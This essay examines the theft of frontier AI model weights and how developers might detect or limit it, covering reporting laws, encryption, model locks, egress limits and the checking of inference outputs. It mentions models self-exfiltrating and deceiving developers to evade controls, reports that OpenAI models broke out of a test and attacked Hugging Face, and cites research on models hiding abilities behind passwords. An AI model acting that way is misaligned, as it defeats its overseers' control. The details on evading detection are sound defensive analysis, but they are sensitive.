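Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and has since said that he is "90% sure" Chinese spies are already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his argument that these insiders could take the models at any time and so cancel any lead the United States builds. This is one former employee's unconfirmed opinion. But if he were right, a government that relied on speed to stay ahead of China would also be speeding up China's progress.

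A government that learned of such a theft might spend more on protecting the next model and rely less on its lead. It might also reconsider who should have access to the stolen model. For example, a developer may have limited a model with strong hacking abilities to a few trusted users to keep it from attackers. If a hostile state has the weights, that restriction still keeps the model from ordinary criminals, but also from defenders whom the state may attack. If it learned of the theft, the developer might offer the model to more hospitals and power companies without releasing it to everyone.

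The developer would also have to decide whether to keep its next model on the systems the last one was stolen from. Companies can improve their security without a theft to prompt them. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security, according to a person who spoke to The Indian Express. But employees had been raising concerns for years by then, and some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Management would have found a confirmed theft harder to ignore than those concerns.

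### Who has to hear about a theft

A developer may prefer to keep a theft quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public, and news that someone had stolen a leading model could hurt those sales. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require reports, but two of the most important American laws don't cover most thefts of weights.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The final version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same condition and takes effect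 on 1 January 2027.

A developer that discovers a silent theft therefore has no duty under either law to report it as a theft, however dangerous the model is. It would have to report if the model had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but an ordinary theft doesn't involve that. Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't create a duty to report other thefts.

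New York's original rule was broader. The 2025 version of its act, published by the New York State Senate, covered the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a model that could help to build a biological weapon would probably have qualified on the day the developer discovered the theft. New York dropped this wording when it brought the act closer to California's law.

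The European Union's code of practice comes much closer to requiring a warning. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report, even if nobody was hurt. Its definition of the term includes access to the weights by an unauthorised person, even without a transfer.

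| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers a report | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | The same | Theft of weights, or reasonable suspicion of it |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
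| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the recipient can do | Review the report and pass it to the governor, legislature, state agencies or federal government | Review the report, pass it to other government bodies and make further rules | Ask for information, demand access to the model or order a recall |

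The European rule is also ambiguous. Its deadlines apply when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach. If a person steals the weights, a developer's lawyers might argue that the model was only the thing stolen and did not lead to the breach. This argument is weak, since the definition of exfiltration expressly includes theft by outsiders. Still, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

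OpenAI reported to the AI Office after its models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say this incident was reportable under the AI Act but future ones may not be.

A report doesn't protect anyone by itself. The NSA's report to Microsoft protected people only because Microsoft wrote a patch and many of its customers installed it. California's Office of Emergency Services can't patch software or arrest a foreign spy, and although it may pass a report on, the law doesn't require it to. Both states also exempt these reports from their public records laws. That probably makes developers more candid, but customers and other developers may never hear of the theft. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of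 Practice* (2025). Even so, recalling the developer's model from the market doesn't remove the thief's copy.

A report may also contain little to act on. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that attacks on AI systems may leave no reliable records, and that an AI supplier's contract may not require it to help investigators.

The person who discovers an incident is often not the one who can act on it, so someone has to connect the two. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI might have worked this out without the announcement, but it could stop the models, while Hugging Face could only defend its own servers.

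A report's usefulness depends partly on what the developer has to include. California requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The European code also covers what the developer has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do, and it requires an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. An official who received the Californian report would know that a theft had happened, but might have to ask the developer whom to warn.

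## The case that a copied file need not become a usable model

A thief who has copied a weight file still has to get the model running. If the thief lacks the key to decrypt the file, the right chips, some of the weights or enough computing power, the copy does no harm yet, and a developer that discovers the theft may be able to keep it harmless. People who hold this view can accept that nobody can recall a copy, but they dispute that most of the harm follows from possession of the weights.

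The earlier condition for in-time detection, D + R < C, can take account of this. Let C be the time at which the last of the file leaves, and let U be the further time the thief needs to turn it into a running model. The developer is then in time if

D + R < C + U.

U can be very short for an ordinary file, since at least one user had the smallest LLaMA model running a day after the leak. It could be unlimited for an encrypted file, but the extra time helps only if the developer can use it to affect the thief's copy.

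### Encrypted weights and their keys

Encryption turns a weight file into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. A key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is only 32 bytes long. The developer can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without letting anyone read them out. A thief who copies terabytes of ciphertext from a storage server then has nothing usable. But such a small key is easy to smuggle out. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, might delay the theft of a weight file for months but would not delay the theft of the key.

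Unlike changing a stolen password, changing an encryption key after a theft does not protect a copy already taken. If the developer re-encrypts its own file with a new key, the old key still opens the stolen copy. Routine key changes can achieve even less, because many companies encrypt a file with one key, encrypt that key with a master key, and often replace only the master key.

The developer has to keep the thief from getting the key that opens the stolen file. It can stop its key server from releasing that key, encrypt its own copies with a new one, check that they open, and then destroy the old key everywhere, including in backups. After that, nobody can open the stolen file unless the thief already has the key or somebody breaks the cipher, so the effect is close to revoking a password.

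Suppose, for illustration, that a thief who holds the ciphertext has a 20 percent chance of getting the key if nobody notices the theft, and that a working copy would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 20. If discovery lets the developer destroy the key in time in three quarters of the cases where the thief would have got it, the expected loss falls to 5. For an unencrypted file with r = 0.1, discovery only reduces the loss from 100 to 90. Encryption itself accounts for most of the difference between 90 and 5, but it also makes late detection much more effective against the remaining risk.

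Destroying the decryption key after a theft helps only if the thief copied the weights in encrypted form. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server could copy them from its memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has already reached unencrypted weights in this way.

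### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights in use by running the model inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The hardware first signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. If that software is the approved version, the developer's key server sends a key to the protected area, where the weights are decrypted. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a thief who wants readable weights then has to break into that area.

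Confidential computing is particularly useful when a developer rents its machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the owner of a model from the service provider that runs the computers, whose staff could otherwise reach the weights. The security company Irregular, which worked on the paper with Anthropic, notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need RAND's two highest levels of protection.

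Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, but newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent offer these to cloud customers. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) to support the technology.

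Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model differ. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a substantial slowdown, worst when the server handles many requests together, because the system has to encrypt and authenticate everything that crosses the link between the main processor and the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Both papers may be right, since a larger model does more computing for each byte that crosses the link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings removed most of the slowdown on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The slowdown is therefore becoming a weak reason to leave frontier weights unprotected.

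Sources also disagree about whether the protection encrypts the weights in the GPU's own memory. The Blackwell study says it does. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are plaintext there, on both Blackwell and the older Hopper chips, and that access controls keep intruders out. It explains that a GPU needs the weights at every step and that encrypting its memory would slow it down too much. This account is more specific and probably correct. If so, a flaw in the access controls could expose the whole model.

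NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that the company's confidential computing does not stop, including flaws in the developer's own software inside the protected area, a compromised administrator of the key-release system, physical attacks, and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that an attacker can use to work out a secret). Researchers have demonstrated physical and side-channel attacks on similar protections in Intel and AMD processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, cites an attack that leaked encrypted data from an Intel processor through the performance counters of a neighbouring core. Physical attacks require access to the machine, which most criminals cannot get but a state could by recruiting a data-centre technician.

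The developer's own researchers may also be a problem, because they often need to work with weights directly. If they can take decrypted copies out of the protected area, a dishonest colleague can too.

If a thief copies ciphertext from such a system, the developer can destroy the key. It can also check the key server's records for any release of the key to a machine it does not recognise, which may show whether the thief can open the file. If the thief broke into the protected area and took readable weights, the developer can repair the flaw before the next model arrives, but the stolen copy will still run.

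### Models locked to a chip or a password

Some researchers have tried to build the protection into the model, so that even a readable copy works badly without a secret. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, found such locks much less developed than methods for proving who owns a model. A thief would naturally try to retrain the model until it works without the secret, so a lock's usefulness depends largely on how well it survives retraining.

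*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of tying a model to particular chips. For the "soft" locks, a model was trained to work well only in a form that the authorised chips handle efficiently, so it became inaccurate or slow on other chips. For image classifiers with one setting of the lock, retraining for about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. With two other settings, retraining did not bring the model back to the level of an unlocked one. For a small language model, removing the lock took about as much work as teaching an ordinary model the same task.

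A thief could also leave the lock in place and imitate the authorised chip in software. In a test on a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the model's speed. A company with millions of customers would find that expensive, but a group that wanted help with one attack probably would not mind.

The researchers' "hard" locks scramble the weights with a key that the chip supplies. One version derived the key from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys, and two different Nvidia products in the tests produced the same one. For the small model they tested, trying every key would take roughly 16 days on a single processor at 1.3 seconds per attempt. A stronger version used tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory, which can supply more than 256 bits, far too many to guess.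 The researchers warn that none of their locks is secure on its own. Anyone who gets hold of an authorised chip may be able to use the model.

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock for larger generative models. The lock mixes together the values of the neurons that most affect the model's output, then shuffles the result in an order that only a chip with the secret key can undo. In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, all four were useless without the key. Running them with a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1 percent to the computation. In the strongest attacks tested, an optimisation program tried to recover the original order by comparing the locked model's answers with those of a working one. It put at most 86 percent of the protected neurons back in place when the key was smallest, and at most 38 percent when it was largest, which was too few to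 restore the model.

That is encouraging, but each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one GPU, and a state could spend far more. The researchers argue that retraining with a wrong key could cost more than training a model from scratch, but they did not test this. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the locked part. The method needs a special circuit in the chip, so a developer can't use it on the GPUs it already has.

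In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that retraining defeated three older key-based locks. They locked an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to recognise other pictures. People without the key could then use the new model almost normally. In the worst case, it was right 93.4 percent of the time without the key and 94.3 percent with it.

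Wang and colleagues' own method removes about 5 percent of the model, chosen from the most influential parts, and uses the missing values as the key. The owner changes only those parts in later updates, so updating the model does not weaken the lock. In their test, an attacker retrained the locked model with up to a fifth of the original training data. On a set of clothing pictures with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, the attacker reached 28.3 percent, against 92.6 percent for an authorised user. The method has not been tested against a thief with more data, and Wang and colleagues did not try it on models that generate text. They caution that the abilities of generative models may be spread more widely through the model, which could make a small key less effective.

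Locks that depend on a secret phrase are easier to add because they need no special hardware. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a language model to answer properly only when the user includes a "wake word". But Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that retraining on a few good examples is often enough to remove such a lock. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, retraining on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Retraining on one kind of problem also tended to unlock others.

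Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether a model could hide abilities from its testers, but their result applies equally to a thief. The thief's main difficulty is finding good examples for retraining. Retraining on poor answers recovered less of the hidden ability, so a lock might last longer if the stolen model was better than any other model or expert the thief could consult. Even then, a thief who could recognise good answers might reward the model for giving them, which recovered most of the ability in many of the tests.

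Another kind of lock leaves the model usable but makes it harder to alter. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) proposes this for models whose weights the developer publishes. The method replaces part of each layer with a structure that gives much the same results but is harder to retrain. A thief could run the model immediately but would have to spend more to train out its refusals. That would weaken one premise of the case against late detection, although a rich thief could still afford the retraining.

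At the other extreme, a manufacturer can build the weights permanently into a chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that each run a single model at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. A server with these chips needs no weight file that an intruder could copy. But the developer still has the file used to design the chip, and the manufacturer may have a copy too.

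A developer that discovers the theft of a locked model can still try to keep the key from the thief. If the key is in a chip, the developer can look for missing chips and refuse to activate new ones for customers it doesn't trust. If the key is a phrase, it can check who knows the phrase and remove it from old messages and logs. Changing the phrase would protect only new versions of the model. None of these steps stops the thief from retraining the copy in private, so unless the lock is much stronger than the ones researchers have broken, the developer gains only a delay it can't do much with.

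### Incomplete copies and weights that keep changing

A language model runs its calculations through dozens of layers, each using the output of the one before. If a thief is missing the middle layers, the later ones receive numbers they cannot use properly, so half a model is worth far less than half as much as a whole one.

Brown and colleagues assume this without testing it, but one of their experiments offers some support. They retrained damaged copies of a small model on a billion tokens of text, which repaired much of the damage. When they gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored no better than chance on a standard exam. Retraining with little compute can repair weights that are roughly right, but it probably can't replace most of a model.

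A model may still work with a large part missing, though. Li and colleagues cite research in which removing a quarter of the layers from a Llama model with 13 billion weights made it only slightly worse. Those researchers could choose which layers to remove, while a thief who loses the connection can use only what has arrived. Still, the thief may have a usable model even if the developer interrupts the transfer at 90 percent.

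Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers make fragments harder to combine by continually changing the stored weights. This is possible because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same model. Suppose part of a model uses two tables of weights, A and B, only through their product AB. The developer can choose an invertible matrix M and store AM and M⁻¹B instead. Since

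AM × M⁻¹B = AB,

the model gives the same answers, even though nearly all the stored numbers are different. An hour later, the server switches to another matrix, N. A thief who took AM during the first hour and N⁻¹B during the second has two tables that do not fit together.

If changing the weights regularly worked perfectly as a defence, parts copied from different versions would not work together, and a thief would have to copy the whole model between one change and the next. Suppose an egress limit stretches the transfer over 30 days and the weights change daily. The thief would then get at most about a thirtieth of any one version. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to the defence can undo much of it, although they showed this for only one layer and found recovering a whole model much harder.

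A developer that discovers a partial theft gains most by cutting off the intruder's access. It can also change the weights immediately, so that if the intruder has kept a hidden way in, any parts stolen later will be harder to combine with the earlier ones. Changing the weights makes no difference once the intruder has copied a complete set from one version.

### Denying the thief computing power

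The weights of a frontier model have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Brown and colleagues use 1.8 trillion weights as an estimate for a model like GPT-4. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a Blackwell B200 has about 180. Quantising the weights, as somebody did with Mistral's leaked model, reduces the number of chips needed.

| Bits per weight | Size of the model | H100 chips needed | B200 chips needed |
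|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 45 | 20 |
| 8 | 1.8 TB | 23 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.9 TB | 12 | 5 |

These are minimum numbers, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Even so, one server with eight B200s could hold the 4-bit version. Renting it at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $17,000 a month. Jet Night, the underground service that sells AI access for $60 a month, could pay for that with fewer than 300 subscribers, though one server might not be enough to serve them all well.

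Serving the public takes much more hardware. In their estimates, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text, or 5,000 words, a day. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 7.7 million tokens per second. If an eight-chip server could produce 10,000 tokens per second, a company would need around 770 servers, or more than 6,000 chips, before allowing for busy hours. The true number could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model.

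How much export controls on chips limit the use of stolen weights depends on who has the weights and what they want to do with them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese companies still run their own large models, such as Kimi K3, so the Chinese government could almost certainly find enough chips to use a stolen model for hacking or military research. It would have more trouble offering the model to hundreds of millions of people, and the chips used for that would be unavailable for other work. Discovering the theft might prompt stricter enforcement, but that would not remove the chips already in China.

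A company that wanted to sell a stolen model widely would be easier to stop. It would need thousands of chips, a data centre, and customers who knew where to find it. If the developer discovered the theft before the launch, it could warn cloud companies and chip suppliers, who would have good reason not to help. Detecting the theft after the copying might then prevent much of the commercial loss.

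A criminal group may need only one server, and export controls are not designed to stop it from getting one. Checks on cloud customers might do more. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. The identity checks could make it harder to rent a server anonymously, but the reporting rule would not cover a thief who only runs a stolen model. Criminals can also get around the identity checks by using stolen cloud accounts, as they already do in LLMjacking.

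A cloud company that hears about a theft could look for the stolen model on its own machines, but it might have trouble recognising a copy that the thief had altered. Confidential computing, which keeps the company's staff from seeing a developer's weights, would also keep them from seeing that a customer was running stolen ones. The company could still check who was paying for the server, or refuse to offer confidential computing to customers it couldn't identify.

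## Whether a theft can be noticed before the copying finishes

A developer that stops the copying before it finishes doesn't have to worry about where the thief might find chips or whether a cloud company would recognise the stolen model. To do so, it must discover the theft and react (D + R) in less time than the theft takes (C). How realistic that is depends heavily on how fast data can leave the developer's network.

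### How long the copying takes

The copying time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the data leaves:

time = size ÷ outgoing rate.

Brown and colleagues estimate that a model like GPT-4 takes up 3.6 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so that is 28.8 trillion bits.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 48 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 8 hours |
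| 100 gigabytes a day | 36 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | Nearly 10 years |

Connections of 10 gigabits a second are common in data centres, so a thief who meets no obstacle could take the whole model in under an hour. Companies commonly serve quantised versions of their models that are half or a quarter of the original size. A thief who took a quarter-size version would need 12 minutes at the highest rate in the table, or nine days at 100 gigabytes a day.

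### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best figures on the speed of intrusions come from security companies' statistics on their own cases. These companies sell detection and response, their clients may not be typical, and none of the figures are specific to model weights.

The fastest intruders start taking data within minutes or hours. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries, puts the time from entry to data theft at 72 minutes in the fastest cases. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that it was down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes. Criminals in its cases took an average of 29 minutes to get from the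 first computer they broke into to others on the same network, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

These figures show how soon a theft can begin and don't include the copying time. An intruder who reached the weights after 72 minutes and copied them at 10 gigabits a second would finish two hours after getting in. An AI company's weights are probably harder to reach than the files in a typical case, but the intruder may not have to break through every barrier. In nearly 90 percent of Palo Alto Networks' investigations, weaknesses in how the victim managed accounts and logins contributed materially, and the intruders often logged in with stolen credentials.

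Victims take much longer to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got hired as IT workers, and Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

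Spies using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such intruders, they can no longer see how the break-in happened. An AI developer in that position might also be unable to tell whether the intruders had copied its model weights.

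Even the 14-day median may understate how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves by demanding money, which a thief who only wants to use the model won't do. Attackers are also less likely now to alert victims by encrypting their data. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, they did so in 78 percent of extortion cases in 2025, compared with more than 90 percent in earlier years. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations. The median also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered yet.

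An AI company should find unusual activity easier to recognise than most victims do. As Brown and colleagues point out, the servers that run a model only take in requests and send back answers in a predictable format. But the amount of work varies a lot from one request to the next, which could hide some of what an intruder does.

Dividing the size of the model by the dwell time gives the rate at which an intruder who started on the first day would have to copy to finish before the victim noticed. That rate is about 257 gigabytes a day for a dwell time of 14 days, 30 for 122 days, and 9 for 400 days. A developer that was no quicker to discover spies than Mandiant's median client, which took 122 days, would therefore have to hold them below 30 gigabytes a day, and even that limit would not stop all of the half who went unnoticed for longer.

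### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit gives the developer more time, though it doesn't make anyone better at spotting intruders.

Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the new model needed them, but could not rule it out. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". If an unusual amount of data starts to leave, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough to make it very hard for a thief to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking deep into its systems. It did not say what the limit was, so outsiders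 can't tell which row of the table applies.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits on outbound data transfer experimental and says the company may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. It also says Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. These exceptions could matter more than the limits, because a thief who takes over an engineer's account may be able to use any fast route that engineers have for sending a model to another data centre.

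According to the report, ASL-3 does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, because the model should not add much to the harm they can already do. So the standard is not meant to stop the spies with the 122-day median, although a limit on outgoing data would presumably slow them too.

The developer also can't lower the limit indefinitely, because customers need their answers. RAND notes that people expect to reach these models online at any time, which restricts how far a developer can isolate them. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, legitimate traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day, which would total about 3 terabytes, nearly as much data as the model itself.

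The developer therefore has to restrict what data may leave and by which route, as well as cap total traffic. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require reading the whole weight file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. If only answers to customers may leave the servers, an intruder can't simply send the file out. The intruder has to pose as many customers and smuggle the weights out inside the answers, which is far slower.

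A separate limit on each server's outgoing data would miss a theft spread across enough servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 3.6-terabyte model, each server would send only 360 megabytes, which takes about three seconds at 1 gigabit a second. A limit on the total data sent over the connections these servers share would catch such a theft.

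### The chance that a copy finishes unnoticed

A slow copy gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the developer has a chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, and the copying takes T days, the thief has to escape notice on every one of them. The chance that the copy finishes unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T.

A thief who needs 30 days to copy the weights and faces a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day has a 97 percent chance of finishing. If the daily chance of detection is 5 percent, the chance of finishing falls to 21 percent. A long copying time therefore helps a developer little if its daily chance of detecting the theft is very low.

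Brown and colleagues used this formula to study how much a thief gains by shrinking the file before sending it. They assumed the thief could get data out only through answers to customers. The times below use their estimates most favorable to the thief, with 200,000 customer accounts and a file shrunk to 1/32 of its original size.

| What each user receives in a day | Time for the original file | Time for the smaller file |
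|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus half an hour of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With text and images, the smaller file cuts the copying time from months to days. If the daily chance of detection were 5 percent, the thief's chance of success would rise from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. At the 0.1 percent that Brown and colleagues assumed, it would rise only from 89 to more than 99 percent. Shrinking the file therefore helps a thief most against a developer that is good at detection.

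Whether a thief could shrink a frontier model that far is uncertain. Brown and colleagues did most of their tests on small models. After they shrank one with 1.5 billion weights to about a fourteenth of its size and retrained it, its score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. At about a twenty-eighth, it scored 48.4 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about a tenth of its size, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

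They suggest that larger models may be easier to shrink. In a model with 70 billion weights, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals even after extreme reduction, but they lacked the resources to test fully how well the compressed model worked. The 32-fold reduction is therefore an extrapolation for a model of GPT-4's size. The fourfold reduction that companies already use in normal service is much better established, and it would cut the 118 days to 29.

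The formula also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however fast the thief works, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In practice, taking more data each day probably makes the theft easier to notice. Suppose that doubling the speed doubles the daily chance of detection. The thief then runs twice the risk for half as many days, and the overall chance of escaping hardly changes. In symbols, if a thief takes v gigabytes a day from a file of S gigabytes, and p = k × v for some small constant k, then

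(1 − kv)^(S/v) ≈ e^(−kS).

Under this assumption, the result depends on the file size S but not on the copying speed v, so a thief gains nothing by copying slowly and a lot by making the file smaller.

If an alarm sounds only when traffic exceeds a fixed level, a thief who knows or guesses that level can stay just below it and run almost no risk of detection, however long the copying takes. The alarm limits how fast the thief can copy the weights, but to catch a patient thief the developer needs a way to recognise stolen data in traffic that looks normal.

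### Checking the answers

Two studies have tested a way to detect stolen data hidden in a language model's text answers. The model chooses each token partly at random, and the server generates the random choices from a starting number called a seed. A trusted machine with the same model, request and seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same answer. If an intruder has altered the server's answer to carry stolen data, some of its tokens will differ from the trusted machine's.

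*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a system in which the developer records every request, answer and seed, and a separate machine recalculates a random sample of the answers. The security team investigates any large discrepancy. A thief must then either send a lot of data and get caught, or send so little that it passes for ordinary variation. The study is meant to show how slowly a thief would have to send data to remain undetected.

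On a model with 30 billion weights, checking the answers reduced the data that could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of what could leak otherwise, which slows a thief down more than 200-fold. In the paper's example, a 1-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of about one. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but the example works only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. At 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day, the theft would take eight days without any checking.

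The example also assumes that a thief can fill all the outgoing traffic with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could use at most a tenth of it without making the answers look wrong. That thief would need ten days without checking, so checking that raised the time to 200 days would slow the theft 20-fold. This would still be very useful, because a theft that might have finished before anyone noticed would instead take more than six months.

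The paper gives the false alarm rate as one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another. A service that answers millions of requests a day could perhaps investigate the flags produced at the lower rate, at least if it checks only a sample, but the higher rate would produce far too many for its security team to handle.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) focuses on false alarms. Honest servers also produce a few unexpected tokens, because tiny rounding differences between machines occasionally change which token is chosen when the choice is close. In tests on four models with up to 32 billion weights, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one such token, so an alarm triggered by every discrepancy would sound almost constantly. Keri Warr, a co-author of both studies, works at Anthropic.

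The method adds up evidence over many answers. It first measures how often discrepancies of different sizes occur in honest traffic. Each later answer then raises a running score if it contains more discrepancy than expected and lowers it otherwise. An alarm sounds when the score passes a fixed level. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, no matter how long monitoring lasts. This holds only while the requests and software resemble those in the initial measurements, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements after an update or a change in what customers ask.

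The researchers tested the method against a weaker attacker, who did not know the seeds, and a stronger one, who did. The alarm sounded every time against the weaker attacker, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. By then, the attacker would have extracted roughly 100 bytes or less, judging by the average length of the honest answers. Honest answers set aside for the test triggered no false alarms. But the researchers built their test sequences by drawing repeatedly from only 250 such answers per model, so the result is weak evidence about rare events in a service with millions of users.

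The stronger attacker often escaped detection. On two models, the alarm reliably caught this attacker at the highest leak rate in the main tests, but it missed most or all of the slowest leaks within 250 answers. On the other two, it caught almost nothing at any of the three rates. Both of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They produced more large discrepancies even without tampering, which made the attacker's harder to detect. Many of the largest models have this design, so the result may matter for frontier developers, although the researchers caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

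The leaks that escaped detection were extremely slow. The fastest on the 30-billion-weight model carried about 0.03 bits per token. A service with 100 million users who each receive ten pages a day produces about 670 billion tokens daily. If a thief could use all of them, a 3.6-terabyte model would take nearly four years to leak at that rate. With 200,000 accounts, it would take roughly 1,900 years, or 60 if the file were 32 times smaller. A faster version of the attack might also go unnoticed on that model, but it would have to be 60 times faster to leak even the smaller file in a year through 200,000 accounts.

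At 0.03 bits per token, a typical 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that leaks too slow to carry a whole model could still carry small secrets like this. A developer that relies on encrypted weights therefore shouldn't let the servers that answer customers read the keys, if it can avoid it.

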